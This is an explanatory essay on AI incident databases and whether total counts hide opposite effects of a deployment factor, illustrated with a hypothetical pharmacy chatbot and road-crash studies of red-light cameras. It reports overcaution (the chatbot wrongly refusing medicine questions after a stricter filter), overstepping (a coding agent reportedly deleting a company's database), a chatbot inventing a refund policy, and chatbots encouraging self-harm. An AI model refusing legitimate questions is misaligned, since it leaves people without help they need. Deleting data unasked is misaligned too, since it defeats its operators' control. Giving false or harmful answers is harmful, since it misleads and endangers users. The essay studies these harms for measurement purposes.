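# Counting AI incidents by failure type: do totals hide opposite effects of the same deployment factor?

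## What AI incident databases record

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. A few public databases collect these events, mostly from news stories. Researchers and governments use the databases to track what goes wrong once AI systems are in use. The figure people most often take from them is the total count, which is the number of incidents of all types in a given period, usually a year.

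The total number of incidents can stay the same while the types of incident change. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and records 40 incidents in the first year. In 30, the chatbot gave a wrong answer, such as saying that two drugs were safe to take together when they were not, and a customer fell ill. In the other 10, it refused a question it should have answered, such as what to do after a double dose, and the customer was harmed because they didn't get the advice. The chain then makes the chatbot's safety filter stricter, and the next year it records 12 wrong answers and 28 wrongful refusals. The total is still 40, so a manager who looked only at the total would conclude that the new filter had changed nothing.

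Whether the totals for real AI incidents hide changes of this kind depends first on what gets into the databases.

### From event to record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the way into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The chance that an incident gets through all these stages is its reporting probability, which differs greatly from one kind of event to another. Mengesha and colleagues rate it high for an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media, and low for a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where the press does not write in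 English.

Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database (AIID). By the count of Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions by the first half of 2026, and 4,932 of those came from just 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a human editor then files the article, searches for an existing record of the same event and, if there is none, opens a new one with its own number, the incident ID. To qualify, the article must describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system and some harm or credible near harm, on adequate evidence. The system must also have helped to cause the harm, which editors judge by asking whether the same thing would probably have happened without it. Editors do not investigate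 whether the allegation is true, which is why so many AIID titles contain the word "reportedly".

The editors' choice of what to look into also affects the numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident IDs added to the database between May and July 2026. More than a dozen concern AI-generated or manipulated media in Kosovo's politics. Atherton had come across reports about the election there and went back through the local press to look for more. The same batch includes a failed earthquake warning from February 2023. Atherton tells readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a place or period.

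The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to sort news events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking platform first processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, as hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or as unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The OECD page gives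 the number that remain as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage, such as a report on a family's lawsuit or a magazine retrospective, is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues ran into this when they searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The inflation may well be milder for other subjects, since deaths linked to chatbots attract lawsuits and commentary for years, but a raw AIM total is clearly not a count of separate events.

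The third collection is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. As with AIID, anyone can report an incident, and someone reviews the submission before publication, according to a comparison of the two in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that both draw mainly on news and trade media. AIAAIC has a broader scope than AIID and includes controversies over matters such as job losses and misleading marketing. It also separates "issues" from incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives 1,009 incidents and 411 issues for September 2024,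 so counting the issues as incidents would raise the total by about 40%.

Unlike the public databases, the Standing General Order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, makes reporting mandatory. Companies under the order must report qualifying crashes that involve driver-assistance systems or automated driving systems (ADS), whether or not journalists hear of them. An ADS does the whole driving task while it is engaged, whereas driver assistance leaves a human responsible. The public databases cannot compel anyone to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they rely primarily on citizen reporting and volunteers. *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of workshop slides from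 Carnegie Mellon University, predicts that a mandatory federal repository for AI would bring in first-hand, validated reports. Nobody has built such a repository, so the prediction is untested, though Mengesha and colleagues do put vehicle crash filings in their top tier of evidence. The order covers only vehicles on the road, so it yields no data on chatbots or hiring software.

### Incidents, reports and near misses

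The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups reports, which are documents, under the incident they describe. When Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, AIID held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them. One entry from 2026 concerns a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. If a regulator later opens an inquiry into the obstruction, AIID's editors will attach the notice to the existing incident, and the number of incidents will stay the same. Counting reports instead would largely measure press attention.

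Incidents vary in size. In Atherton's list, one incident ID covers a humanoid robot reportedly kicking a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang, and another covers Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banning more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Paeth and colleagues discuss a harder case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can count the scandal as one incident or count the harm to each family separately. The AIID guide allows a coordinated campaign to have one incident ID and an episode within it to have another.

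A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. AIID calls this "near harm" and counts it as an incident. Paeth and colleagues give the example of an early entry about Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, and AIM files potential harm under hazards. One AIM entry, about criminals using AI against financial institutions, is labeled a hazard because the article warned of a threat that AIM could not tie to any specific attack.

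Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary inconvenience, and they say that a product's failure to answer is not in itself a harm. They also exclude wrong answers that nobody relied on. But a wrong answer that someone acted on leaves evidence, perhaps a hospital visit or a court filing, whereas a person whose question a chatbot refuses will often go elsewhere, and any harm from the delay is hard to trace to the refusal. In the pharmacy example, a database could therefore record most of the fall in wrong answers and miss much of the rise in refusals.

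### What went wrong, and what damage it did

A failure type is a category for what went wrong, such as a wrong answer, a wrongful refusal or a rear-end crash. A harm type is a category for the resulting damage, such as injury or financial loss. Failures of the same type can lead to different harms. Discord's moderation system reportedly mistook harmless images for forbidden ones, and people lost their accounts. A facial recognition system reportedly mistook a Florida crab fisherman for a suspect, which led to a wrongful arrest. Both failures are false matches. Different types of failure can also lead to the same harm. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian and an earthquake warning system that fails to issue an alert can both end in physical injury.

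One incident can also have several harm types. An OECD entry from October 2026, about a manipulated video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor, lists three: reputational, psychological, and human or fundamental rights. Other incidents have no obvious failure type. Of the 148 AIID entries in Atherton's list, 27 fall under scams and impersonation and another 25 under political influence operations. In many of these cases, the software that made the fake video or voice did what its user wanted, so a classification by failure type needs a category for deliberate misuse.

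A taxonomy is a defined set of categories with rules for assigning incidents to them, and those in use sort incidents by either cause or harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy sorts by cause. According to the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *GMF* page, a coder labels the system's purpose, its technology and the technical reason it failed, and marks each label as "known" or "potential" because news stories seldom give technical detail. The most common known reason, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which means roughly that a system performed poorly in conditions unlike those it had learned from. None of the five most common reasons would distinguish wrongful refusals from other failures. CSET's taxonomy sorts by harm. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* page, coders look for an entity that experienced a harm and a direct link from that harm to the behaviour of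 an AI system, and two people classify each incident independently. In 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues, only 188 AIID incidents had GMF labels and 214 had CSET labels. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody had yet applied any taxonomy to the whole database.

A deployment factor is a feature of how or where people use a system that they can change or compare. One example is the strictness of the pharmacy's filter. Another is human review, since a bank can let software reject loan applications by itself or have an employee confirm each decision. A third is whether a computer or a person drives a car. CSET's coders already record something close to human review. They note whether a system acted alone, acted while a person watched and could override it, or only made suggestions to a person who decided.

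### Counts, rates and shares

A count is the number of incidents. A rate is the count divided by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or conversations held. A share is one type's portion of all recorded incidents, and the shares together are the total's composition. If the pharmacy's chatbot held 2 million conversations in the first year and 4 million in the second, its incident count could double while its rate per conversation stayed the same.

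| | Count, year 1 | Count, year 2 | Rate per million, year 1 | Rate per million, year 2 | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 75% | 30% |
| Wrongful refusals | 10 | 28 | 5 | 7 | 25% | 70% |
| All incidents | 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The total count stayed the same, but the overall rate halved. The rate of wrong answers fell, while the rate of wrongful refusals rose. If the stricter filter caused both changes, this one deployment factor had opposite effects on the two failure types. That conclusion depends on the exposure figure. If the chatbot had held 8 million conversations in the second year, with the same counts and shares, the refusal rate would have been 3.5 per million, lower than in the first year, and both failure types would have become rarer per conversation.

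Aviation has long had figures for how far passengers fly, so deaths can be measured against distance. The AI Incident Database (AIID) cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows the comparable figure for use, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

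### How to read the records

The simplest way to use such records is to count them all, which requires no agreement on categories. Road-safety research suggests analysing each type separately, because a road feature can make one type of crash more common and another less common, and a total combines the two effects. Mengesha and colleagues argue for measuring exposure first, because a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. One objection to their approach is that a rate is only as reliable as the exposure figure used to calculate it.

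These views differ on three questions. The first is whether deployment factors push different AI failure types in opposite directions. If they rarely do, the total loses little. The second is whether incident reports can reveal such effects, given that they arrive without exposure data and some types of failure reach the databases far more easily than others. The third is whether the failure categories are stable enough across coders and years to split the records by.

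## The case for using the total count

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, lists among its highlights that AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed under 100 until 2022. For AIM, the chapter gives monthly figures, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. Other organisations republish the totals, such as Our World in Data, whose *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) presents the AIID series as a public indicator.

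Stanford HAI treats AIID as its main source because of its "reliability and stable incident records". Checking entries by hand improves the records but slows additions, and the coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. Stanford HAI also warns that the totals for past years keep changing. Each entry is dated by when the event happened, and editors keep finding old events. In early 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and added Croatian scam videos from 2023 and 2024. At least 37 of the entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 concern events dated 2025. Stanford HAI published its 2025 total in April, before those entries were listed, and they alone would raise it by about 10%. Counts made around the same time can also differ. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 346 AIID incidents for 2025.

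Newer totals count entries by the date editors created them. According to Atherton, the AI Incident Database (AIID) gained 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025 and another 108 by the end of January 2026. It gained 109 and 148 in the next two quarters. By late September, the newest entry on its home page was number 1697, 79 higher than the last one in Atherton's summer list. AIM held about 17,048 entries in mid-September, according to the OECD, but that figure includes hazards, whereas Stanford HAI's monthly figures cover only incidents.

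### Counting without sorting

An editor who counts incidents has to decide only whether each event is one. Counting by type also requires deciding what kind of incident it is, which is often harder. Atherton sorted the 109 entries from February to April into eleven groups and the 148 from May to July into ten, with different headings. The first list has one group for AI agents that went wrong in ordinary work, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's database, and another for cyberattacks and other misuse. Atherton notes that the two groups overlap. The second list puts both kinds of event under one heading. A reader can compare the two totals directly, but would have to sort the entries again to find out whether agent failures had become more common.

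A total count avoids two problems with using software to sort incidents by type of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a language model that reads the reports in AIID and rates each incident on 13 categories of harm. The model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it still makes some errors. An incident can also have several types of harm, so the category counts add up to more than the number of incidents.

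It still depends on the editors' decisions about what counts as one incident, but so does a breakdown by type.

### Overall burden

Some decisions depend on the total number of incidents. A regulator that has to investigate every reported incident needs enough staff for all of them, whatever their type. The same is true of a company that has to answer every complaint about its chatbot.

A survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey shows that a total can be informative without a breakdown. The share of organisations that reported AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Because the organisations answered for themselves, the survey offers some support for the rise in AIID that does not depend on journalists. This evidence is weaker than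 it looks, because a company that has recently set up a reporting process will also find more incidents.

The burden argument works better for workload than for harm. Stanford HAI illustrates its totals with cases as different as antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok and deepfake videos that led fans of a Chinese actor to send money to scammers. A count weights these cases equally, and it leaves out incidents that were never made public. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios about incidents involving AI agents at leading AI companies. Most had no known effect on the outside world, so AIID would probably exclude many of them, but they far outnumber all the incidents in the database.

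### The net effect of a change

The strongest argument for the total is that it can help someone decide whether to keep a single change. In the pharmacy example, the stricter filter led to 18 fewer wrong answers and 18 more wrongful refusals, so the total stayed at 40. If the chain handled the same number of conversations in both years, and each wrongful refusal did as much harm as each wrong answer, a manager deciding whether to keep the filter would be right to conclude from the total that it made no difference to the amount of harm.

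Separate counts would still help the manager improve the filter, perhaps by loosening it for questions about overdoses. But to decide whether to keep or remove it, the manager has to combine the two effects somehow, and the total does this directly.

If some failures are worse than others, the manager can weight them differently. Counting each wrong answer as twice as harmful as a refusal gives a score of 70 for the first year (30 × 2 + 10) and 52 for the second (12 × 2 + 28), so the filter now looks like an improvement. The weighted score is a single number, but calculating it requires a separate count of each type.

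### Noise

Incident counts vary from year to year by chance, and small counts vary more in proportion to their size. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a year's count and the average, is the square root of the average.

MIT's AI Risk Repository divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. If AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 were spread evenly across the subdomains, each would have about 15.

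| | Average count | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 24 subdomains | 15 | 3.9 | 26% |
| One of 7 domains | 52 | 7.2 | 14% |
| All incidents | 362 | 19 | 5% |

Suppose that incidents of every type become a third more common. A typical subdomain goes from 15 incidents to 20, and the total goes from 362 to about 483. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is the square root of their sum. For the subdomain this is 5.9, so a rise of 5 could easily be chance. For the total it is 29, so a rise of 121 would almost never happen by chance. The actual rise in the total, from 233 to 362, is more than five standard deviations, which is also far too large to be Poisson noise.

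Real incidents are not spread evenly across types. Cybernews classed 179 of its 346 incidents as deepfakes, and the noise in a count that size is only about 7%. The other types have fewer incidents, so their counts are noisier. Entries are also not independent, because an editor who looks into one election may add a dozen incidents at once. If incidents entered the database in batches of four, each batch within one subdomain, all the standard deviations in the table would double. Relative to its size, the total would still vary only about a fifth as much as a subdomain.

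The total's low noise is useful only if the change of interest shows up in the total. In the pharmacy example, wrong answers fell by 18, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and refusals rose by 18, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Each change is nearly three standard deviations, which is fairly strong evidence even with such small numbers. The total did not change, and data from a chain with a hundred times as many customers would only measure that zero more precisely. The total is therefore the better way to reduce noise when most failure types move in the same direction, and broad groups are better when they may not.

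### An index from several sources

Any single database misses many incidents, so one way to strengthen a total is to combine it with other records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, combines four series into an incident index for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The index is meant to be compared with growth in use, much as road-safety statistics compare deaths with miles driven.

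| Series | What it includes | Biases that Trout and colleagues admit |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents involving generative or frontier AI | Press attention raises the count, while underreporting grows as AI becomes routine |
| OpenAI | Notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company's own moderation actions, and reports to a US centre for missing and exploited children | More spending on detection uncovers more violations, and several users may report the same one |
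| Anthropic | Banned accounts, and reports to the same centre | More spending on detection uncovers more violations, and part of the 2024 figure is an estimate |
| Lawsuits | 173 suits over generative or frontier AI, filed from 2023 to 2025 | Filings are mostly American and depend on the legal market as well as on harm |

Trout and colleagues divided each series by its own 2023 value, where one existed, and averaged the results into an index. By 2025 the index was 3.77 times its 2023 level. They recalculated it four times, leaving out one series each time. Without OpenAI's figures it was 2.54, and without AIID's it was 5.94. Incidents in this broad sense more than doubled whichever series they dropped, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which records are included. When they dropped both AIID and the lawsuits, the index rose to 145.8, which they attribute to gaps in the companies'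 data for 2023.

The index also averages growth rates instead of counting events, so the 173 lawsuits influence it as much as all of Anthropic's banned accounts do. It combines harm that happened, harm that a company may have prevented by banning an account, and allegations that no court has yet decided. Trout and colleagues accept that it is a weak measure of how often frontier AI goes wrong.

A decision by Trout and colleagues bears on the claim that a total needs no judgement about type. In 2024 OpenAI removed a large number of shared ChatGPT links in bulk after it withdrew the feature that made them discoverable. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues left them out because they would have dominated the data. That seems sensible, but they could do it only because they knew what kind of action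 each number represented.

### When a total is enough

A total is enough if the deployment factor affects all failure types alike. Suppose the pharmacy switches its chatbot off at weekends, and this cuts both types of failure by a fifth. Wrong answers fall from 30 to 24, refusals from 10 to 8, and the total from 40 to 32. The total falls by the same percentage as each type, so a breakdown would add only noise.

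The total count is also enough if the failure types are equally severe and their mix is fixed. Equal severity makes the total a fair measure of net harm at the site where the incidents were counted. The fixed mix matters when the result is applied elsewhere. The pharmacy's filter multiplied wrong answers by 0.4 and refusals by 2.8, and these effects cancelled out because wrong answers were initially three times as common as refusals. Another chain might start with 10 wrong answers and 30 refusals. If the filter had the same effects there, the chain would have 4 wrong answers and 84 refusals, and its total would rise from 40 to 88.

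Neither part of that second condition is safe to assume for AI incidents in general. Trout and colleagues think that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. The mix of incident types also appears to be changing. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Reported attacks of this type nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while AIID's total rose by 55%, although some of the difference may reflect how hard people were looking for such attacks.

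## The case for analysing each type separately: evidence from road crashes

The pharmacy's filter left one chain's total unchanged and would have more than doubled another's, although its effect on each failure type was the same in both chains. Road-safety researchers routinely deal with this problem, and their models of crash counts show how misleading a total can be. Crashes are a better test case than AI incidents because police classify them by type and highway departments measure traffic.

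### How a total combines its parts

Crash models usually assume that a factor multiplies the rate of each crash type by some amount. If x measures the factor, for example the width of a road's shoulder, the rate of crash type k is:

rateₖ = aₖ · exp(bₖ · x)

The number aₖ is the rate when x is zero, and exp is the exponential function. When the coefficient bₖ is small, it is roughly the proportional change in that type's rate for each extra unit of x. A coefficient of −0.05 means about 5% fewer crashes of that type, and +0.05 means about 5% more.

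The total is the sum of these rates. If x increases slightly, the rate of each type changes by its coefficient times its current rate. Adding up those changes and dividing by the total gives the proportional change in the total for each unit of x:

change in total = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ

Each sₖ is type k's share of all crashes, so the effect on the total is an average of the effects on the separate types, weighted by how common each type is. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest of those effects. If a factor makes every type more common, the total also rises, which is the right direction for every type but the wrong size for most of them. If the factor makes some types more common and others rarer, the total can rise, fall or stay the same.

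For a large change, the same averaging applies to the percentage changes themselves. Suppose an intersection has 60 crashes of type A and 40 of type B in a year, and a new layout cuts type A by 25% and raises type B by 37.5%. The intersection then has 45 crashes of type A and 55 of type B, so the total is still 100. At another intersection, with 30 crashes of type A and 70 of type B, the same percentage changes raise the total by 19%.

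| | Type A | Type B | Total | Harm, if A is five times as severe as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 intersection, before | 60 | 40 | 100 | 340 |
| 60/40 intersection, after | 45 | 55 | 100 | 280 |
| 30/70 intersection, before | 30 | 70 | 100 | 220 |
| 30/70 intersection, after | 22.5 | 96.25 | 118.75 | 208.75 |

An engineer who tested the layout at the 60/40 intersection and looked only at the total number of crashes would expect it to have no effect at the 30/70 intersection. If each type A crash does five times as much harm as a type B crash, the engineer would also miss an 18% fall in harm at the 60/40 intersection. Under the same assumption, the number of crashes and the harm move in opposite directions at the 30/70 intersection.

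The shares also change as x changes, so the total has no single coefficient. If the city introduced the layout gradually, the total at the 60/40 intersection would fall to about 99 halfway through, while type A was still more common, and then rise back to 100. A model that gives the total one fixed coefficient cannot describe this fall and rise, however much data is used to fit it.

### Opposite signs and different sizes

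The formula makes it important to know how often coefficients have opposite signs in practice. In *Differences in causality factors for single and multi-vehicle crashes on two-lane roads*, Ivan, Pasupathy and Ossenbruggen (1999) found that wider shoulders on rural two-lane highways went with fewer single-vehicle crashes and more multi-vehicle crashes. They fitted a separate Poisson regression, a model for counts with the exponential form above, to each type of crash. Longer sight distances went with fewer single-vehicle crashes, while more traffic signals and a higher percentage of trucks went with more multi-vehicle crashes. Of the factors they highlight, only shoulder width was associated with both types.

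A wide shoulder gives a driver who drifts out of the lane room to recover, which would explain the fall in single-vehicle crashes. The rise in multi-vehicle crashes may be due to road conditions rather than the shoulder, because engineers may build wide shoulders where they expect heavy traffic or many turning vehicles. The regression compares existing roads, so it cannot show what would happen if a highway department widened a shoulder.

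Bhowmik, Yasmin and Eluru, in *A Joint Econometric Approach for Modeling Crash Counts by Collision Type*, use guardrails to illustrate how a total can mislead. A guardrail on the left side of an American road prevents head-on crashes by stopping cars from crossing into oncoming traffic. But a car that hits the rail may bounce back into a car travelling the same way. If the extra sideswipes outnumber the head-on crashes prevented, a model of total crashes shows only that guardrails are associated with more crashes, and a reader might conclude that they are dangerous. The actual numbers would depend on the road.

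Other factors are linked to every crash type in the same direction. In *Modeling Crash Types*, Kim, Washington and Oh (2006) studied 837 crashes at rural intersections in Georgia and fitted separate models for six types: angle, head-on, rear-end, pedestrian, and sideswipes in the same and in opposite directions. Heavier traffic, turning lanes and more driveways were associated with more crashes of each type, and wider medians and street lighting with fewer. A model of total crashes would therefore show the right direction for these five factors.

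Kim and colleagues still argue for separate models, because the factors relate to the crash types in different ways and a countermeasure usually targets only some types. That is a good reason to split the data when choosing a countermeasure. It is much weaker evidence that totals hide opposite effects, because effects can differ in size without differing in direction. If a factor cuts one crash type by 40% and another by 5%, someone who looked only at the total would still see that it reduces crashes.

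Shares can also make a factor appear to have opposite effects on different crash types. Jonsson, Lyon and colleagues (2009), in *Differences in the performance of safety performance functions*, modelled how crash types vary with traffic at intersections. With 400 vehicles a day on the minor road, crashes between vehicles from intersecting directions fell from about 50% of the total to about 15% as traffic on the major road rose from 2,000 to 82,000 vehicles a day. The share of crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction rose from about 15% to 55%.

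A type's share falls whenever the type grows more slowly than the total, so these shares don't show that traffic prevents one type and causes the other. If the quiet intersection had 100 crashes over some period and the busy one had 1,000, crashes between intersecting vehicles would have tripled, from 50 to 150, while same-direction crashes would have risen from 15 to 550. Jonsson and colleagues do establish that the mix varies greatly from place to place. Engineers had often estimated the number of each type by multiplying the total by a fixed percentage, and the results show that this produces large errors. By the formula above, the variation in the mix also means that a factor with opposite effects on different types will change the total differently on quiet and busy roads.

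The same caution applies to the most detailed model of crash types. *A Comprehensive Mixed Logit Analysis of Crash Type*, by Chu, Bhat and colleagues, divides 71,481 crashes from a national sample of American police reports for 2011 to 2013 into 20 types, according to how the vehicles collided and whether they were light vehicles, heavy vehicles or motorcycles. Its mixed logit model estimates the probability of each type given the circumstances and lets some effects vary from crash to crash. Every coefficient is relative to a reference type, a light vehicle hitting a stationary object.

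Many of the coefficients have opposite signs for different crash types. For crashes between two light vehicles on an entrance or exit ramp, compared with an undivided two-way road, the average coefficient is +0.628 for rear-end crashes and −1.511 for head-on and angle crashes. The exponential of each coefficient is the factor by which the odds change relative to the reference type, hitting an object. The odds are therefore multiplied by 1.9 for rear-end crashes and by 0.22 for head-on and angle crashes. When police charged a driver with a speeding offence, the coefficients were +1.240 for rear-end crashes and −0.652 for head-on and angle crashes.

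However, the model covers only crashes that have happened. The probabilities of the 20 types must add up to 100%, so by construction any factor that makes one type more probable makes another less probable. For example, snow has a coefficient of −0.924 for angle crashes, rear-end crashes and collisions with pedestrians. This means that a crash in snow is more likely than usual to involve a car sliding into a stationary object, not that snow protects road users. There could be more crashes of all these types in snow, or fewer. Chu and colleagues state that their model does not explain how often crashes occur, although they recommend it for finding safety measures that reduce one type without increasing another. For that purpose, it can only help researchers choose what to investigate. An AI incident database without exposure figures has the same limitation, since it too contains only cases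 in which something went wrong.

### Red-light cameras

Stronger evidence comes from comparing crashes before and after someone changed a factor. One such factor is the red-light camera, which photographs cars that enter an intersection after the light has turned red so that the city can fine the owner. The cameras are meant to prevent right-angle crashes, in which a car running the light hits one coming from the side. But a driver who brakes sharply to avoid a fine may be hit from behind.

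The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covers 132 intersections with cameras in seven American cities and counties. Cities tend to install cameras where there have recently been unusually many crashes. Some of those crashes were bad luck, so the number would probably have fallen anyway (regression to the mean), and a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the cameras' benefit. The study therefore used the empirical Bayes method. It estimated how many crashes each site would have had without a camera by combining the site's own record with a prediction based on similar intersections without cameras at the same level of traffic.

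| | Expected without cameras | Observed with cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −24.6% |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +14.9% |
| Both types together | 4,063 | 4,059 | −0.1% |
| Right-angle crashes with a definite injury | 351 | 296 | −15.7% |
| Rear-end crashes with a definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24.0% |

The cameras prevented about 379 right-angle crashes and caused about 375 rear-end crashes, so the sum of the two barely changed. Both effects are at least about five times their standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Rear-end crashes increased in all seven jurisdictions, by between 7% and 38%, and right-angle crashes fell in six. In most jurisdictions the rise in rear-end crashes was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from the pooled figures and the consistent direction across jurisdictions.

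The two effects almost cancel only because the sites happened to have a particular mix of crash types. With effects of these sizes, the total stays the same when right-angle crashes are 37.7% of the two types combined, and across the 132 sites they were 38.0%. The total would have fallen by about 9% if that share had been 60%, and risen by 7% if it had been 20%.

The two types also differ in severity. By the table's expected figures, 23% of right-angle crashes and 5% of rear-end crashes would have caused a definite injury. The U.S. Department of Transportation commissioned separate cost estimates for different kinds of crash because comparing crash counts gives an inaccurate picture when a measure reduces a severe type and increases a milder one. By those estimates, an average right-angle crash at the camera sites cost about 1.6 times as much as an average rear-end crash. The Federal Highway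 Administration found that the cameras lowered the total cost of crashes by 8.9%, or about $39,000 a year per site. Savings were greatest at sites where right-angle crashes were common relative to rear-end ones, as the formula would predict.

Ko, Geedipally and Walden (2014) also used the empirical Bayes method and found the same pair of effects at 254 intersections in Texas, but a different result for the total. Among crashes that involved red-light running, right-angle crashes fell by 24% and rear-end crashes rose by 37%, yet the total fell by 20%. The total can only have fallen that much if rear-end crashes were a small minority of the crashes counted. Someone who compared only the totals would think that cameras worked in Texas and failed in the federal study, even though right-angle crashes fell by almost the same percentage in both.

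The results of before-and-after studies of new cameras depend on how well the researchers corrected for the choice of sites. Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, avoided this problem by studying what happened when cameras were switched off. Starting in 2006, Houston installed cameras at 66 intersections. In November 2010 its residents narrowly voted to ban them, against the wishes of the mayor's office and the police, and the city switched them off immediately. The ban applied to every camera in the city, whatever the recent crash record at its intersection.

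Houston appears to have picked intersections for its cameras that had a particularly bad year in 2003, and crashes there fell by about half by 2010. Crashes also fell by about half over the same period at the 66 intersections in San Antonio that were most dangerous in 2003, although San Antonio never had cameras.

Gallagher and Fisher used police records from 2003 to 2014 and a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change at the camera intersections with the change at similar intersections over the same years. Their main comparison group was Houston intersections that never had a camera, were at least half a mile from one, and had similar crash records before the vote. After the city removed the cameras, angle crashes increased by 26% and all other crashes decreased by 18%. Total crashes fell by 3%, which was not statistically significant. Angle crashes had been about a third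 of the total, so the share-weighted average of the two effects is also about −3%.

Their explanation is that a fine changes which risk a driver prefers. Without a camera, a driver close to the intersection when the light turns yellow might judge it safer to keep going. If a camera makes a fine for misjudging the light nearly certain, the same driver may brake hard and accept a higher risk of being hit from behind. The pharmacy's stricter filter involves a similar trade-off.

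The result for angle crashes is fragile. When Gallagher and Fisher used Dallas intersections that kept their cameras as the comparison group, the increase in angle crashes after the vote was close to zero, while other crashes fell by 28%. On that comparison, Houston's cameras had caused rear-end and other crashes without preventing many angle crashes. This is plausible because most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic has started to move. The Dallas comparison also qualifies the argument that totals are better at overcoming noise. The fall in non-angle crashes was statistically significant, but the 17% fall in total crashes was not, because the total included angle crashes, which had barely changed.

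The evidence from systematic reviews is stronger for the rise in rear-end crashes than for the fall in right-angle ones. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) combined 38 studies, most of them American or Australian. On average, right-angle crashes fell by 24% and rear-end crashes rose by 19%. But only five of the studies had a low risk of bias, and in the studies that controlled better for other influences, the fall in right-angle crashes was not statistically significant.

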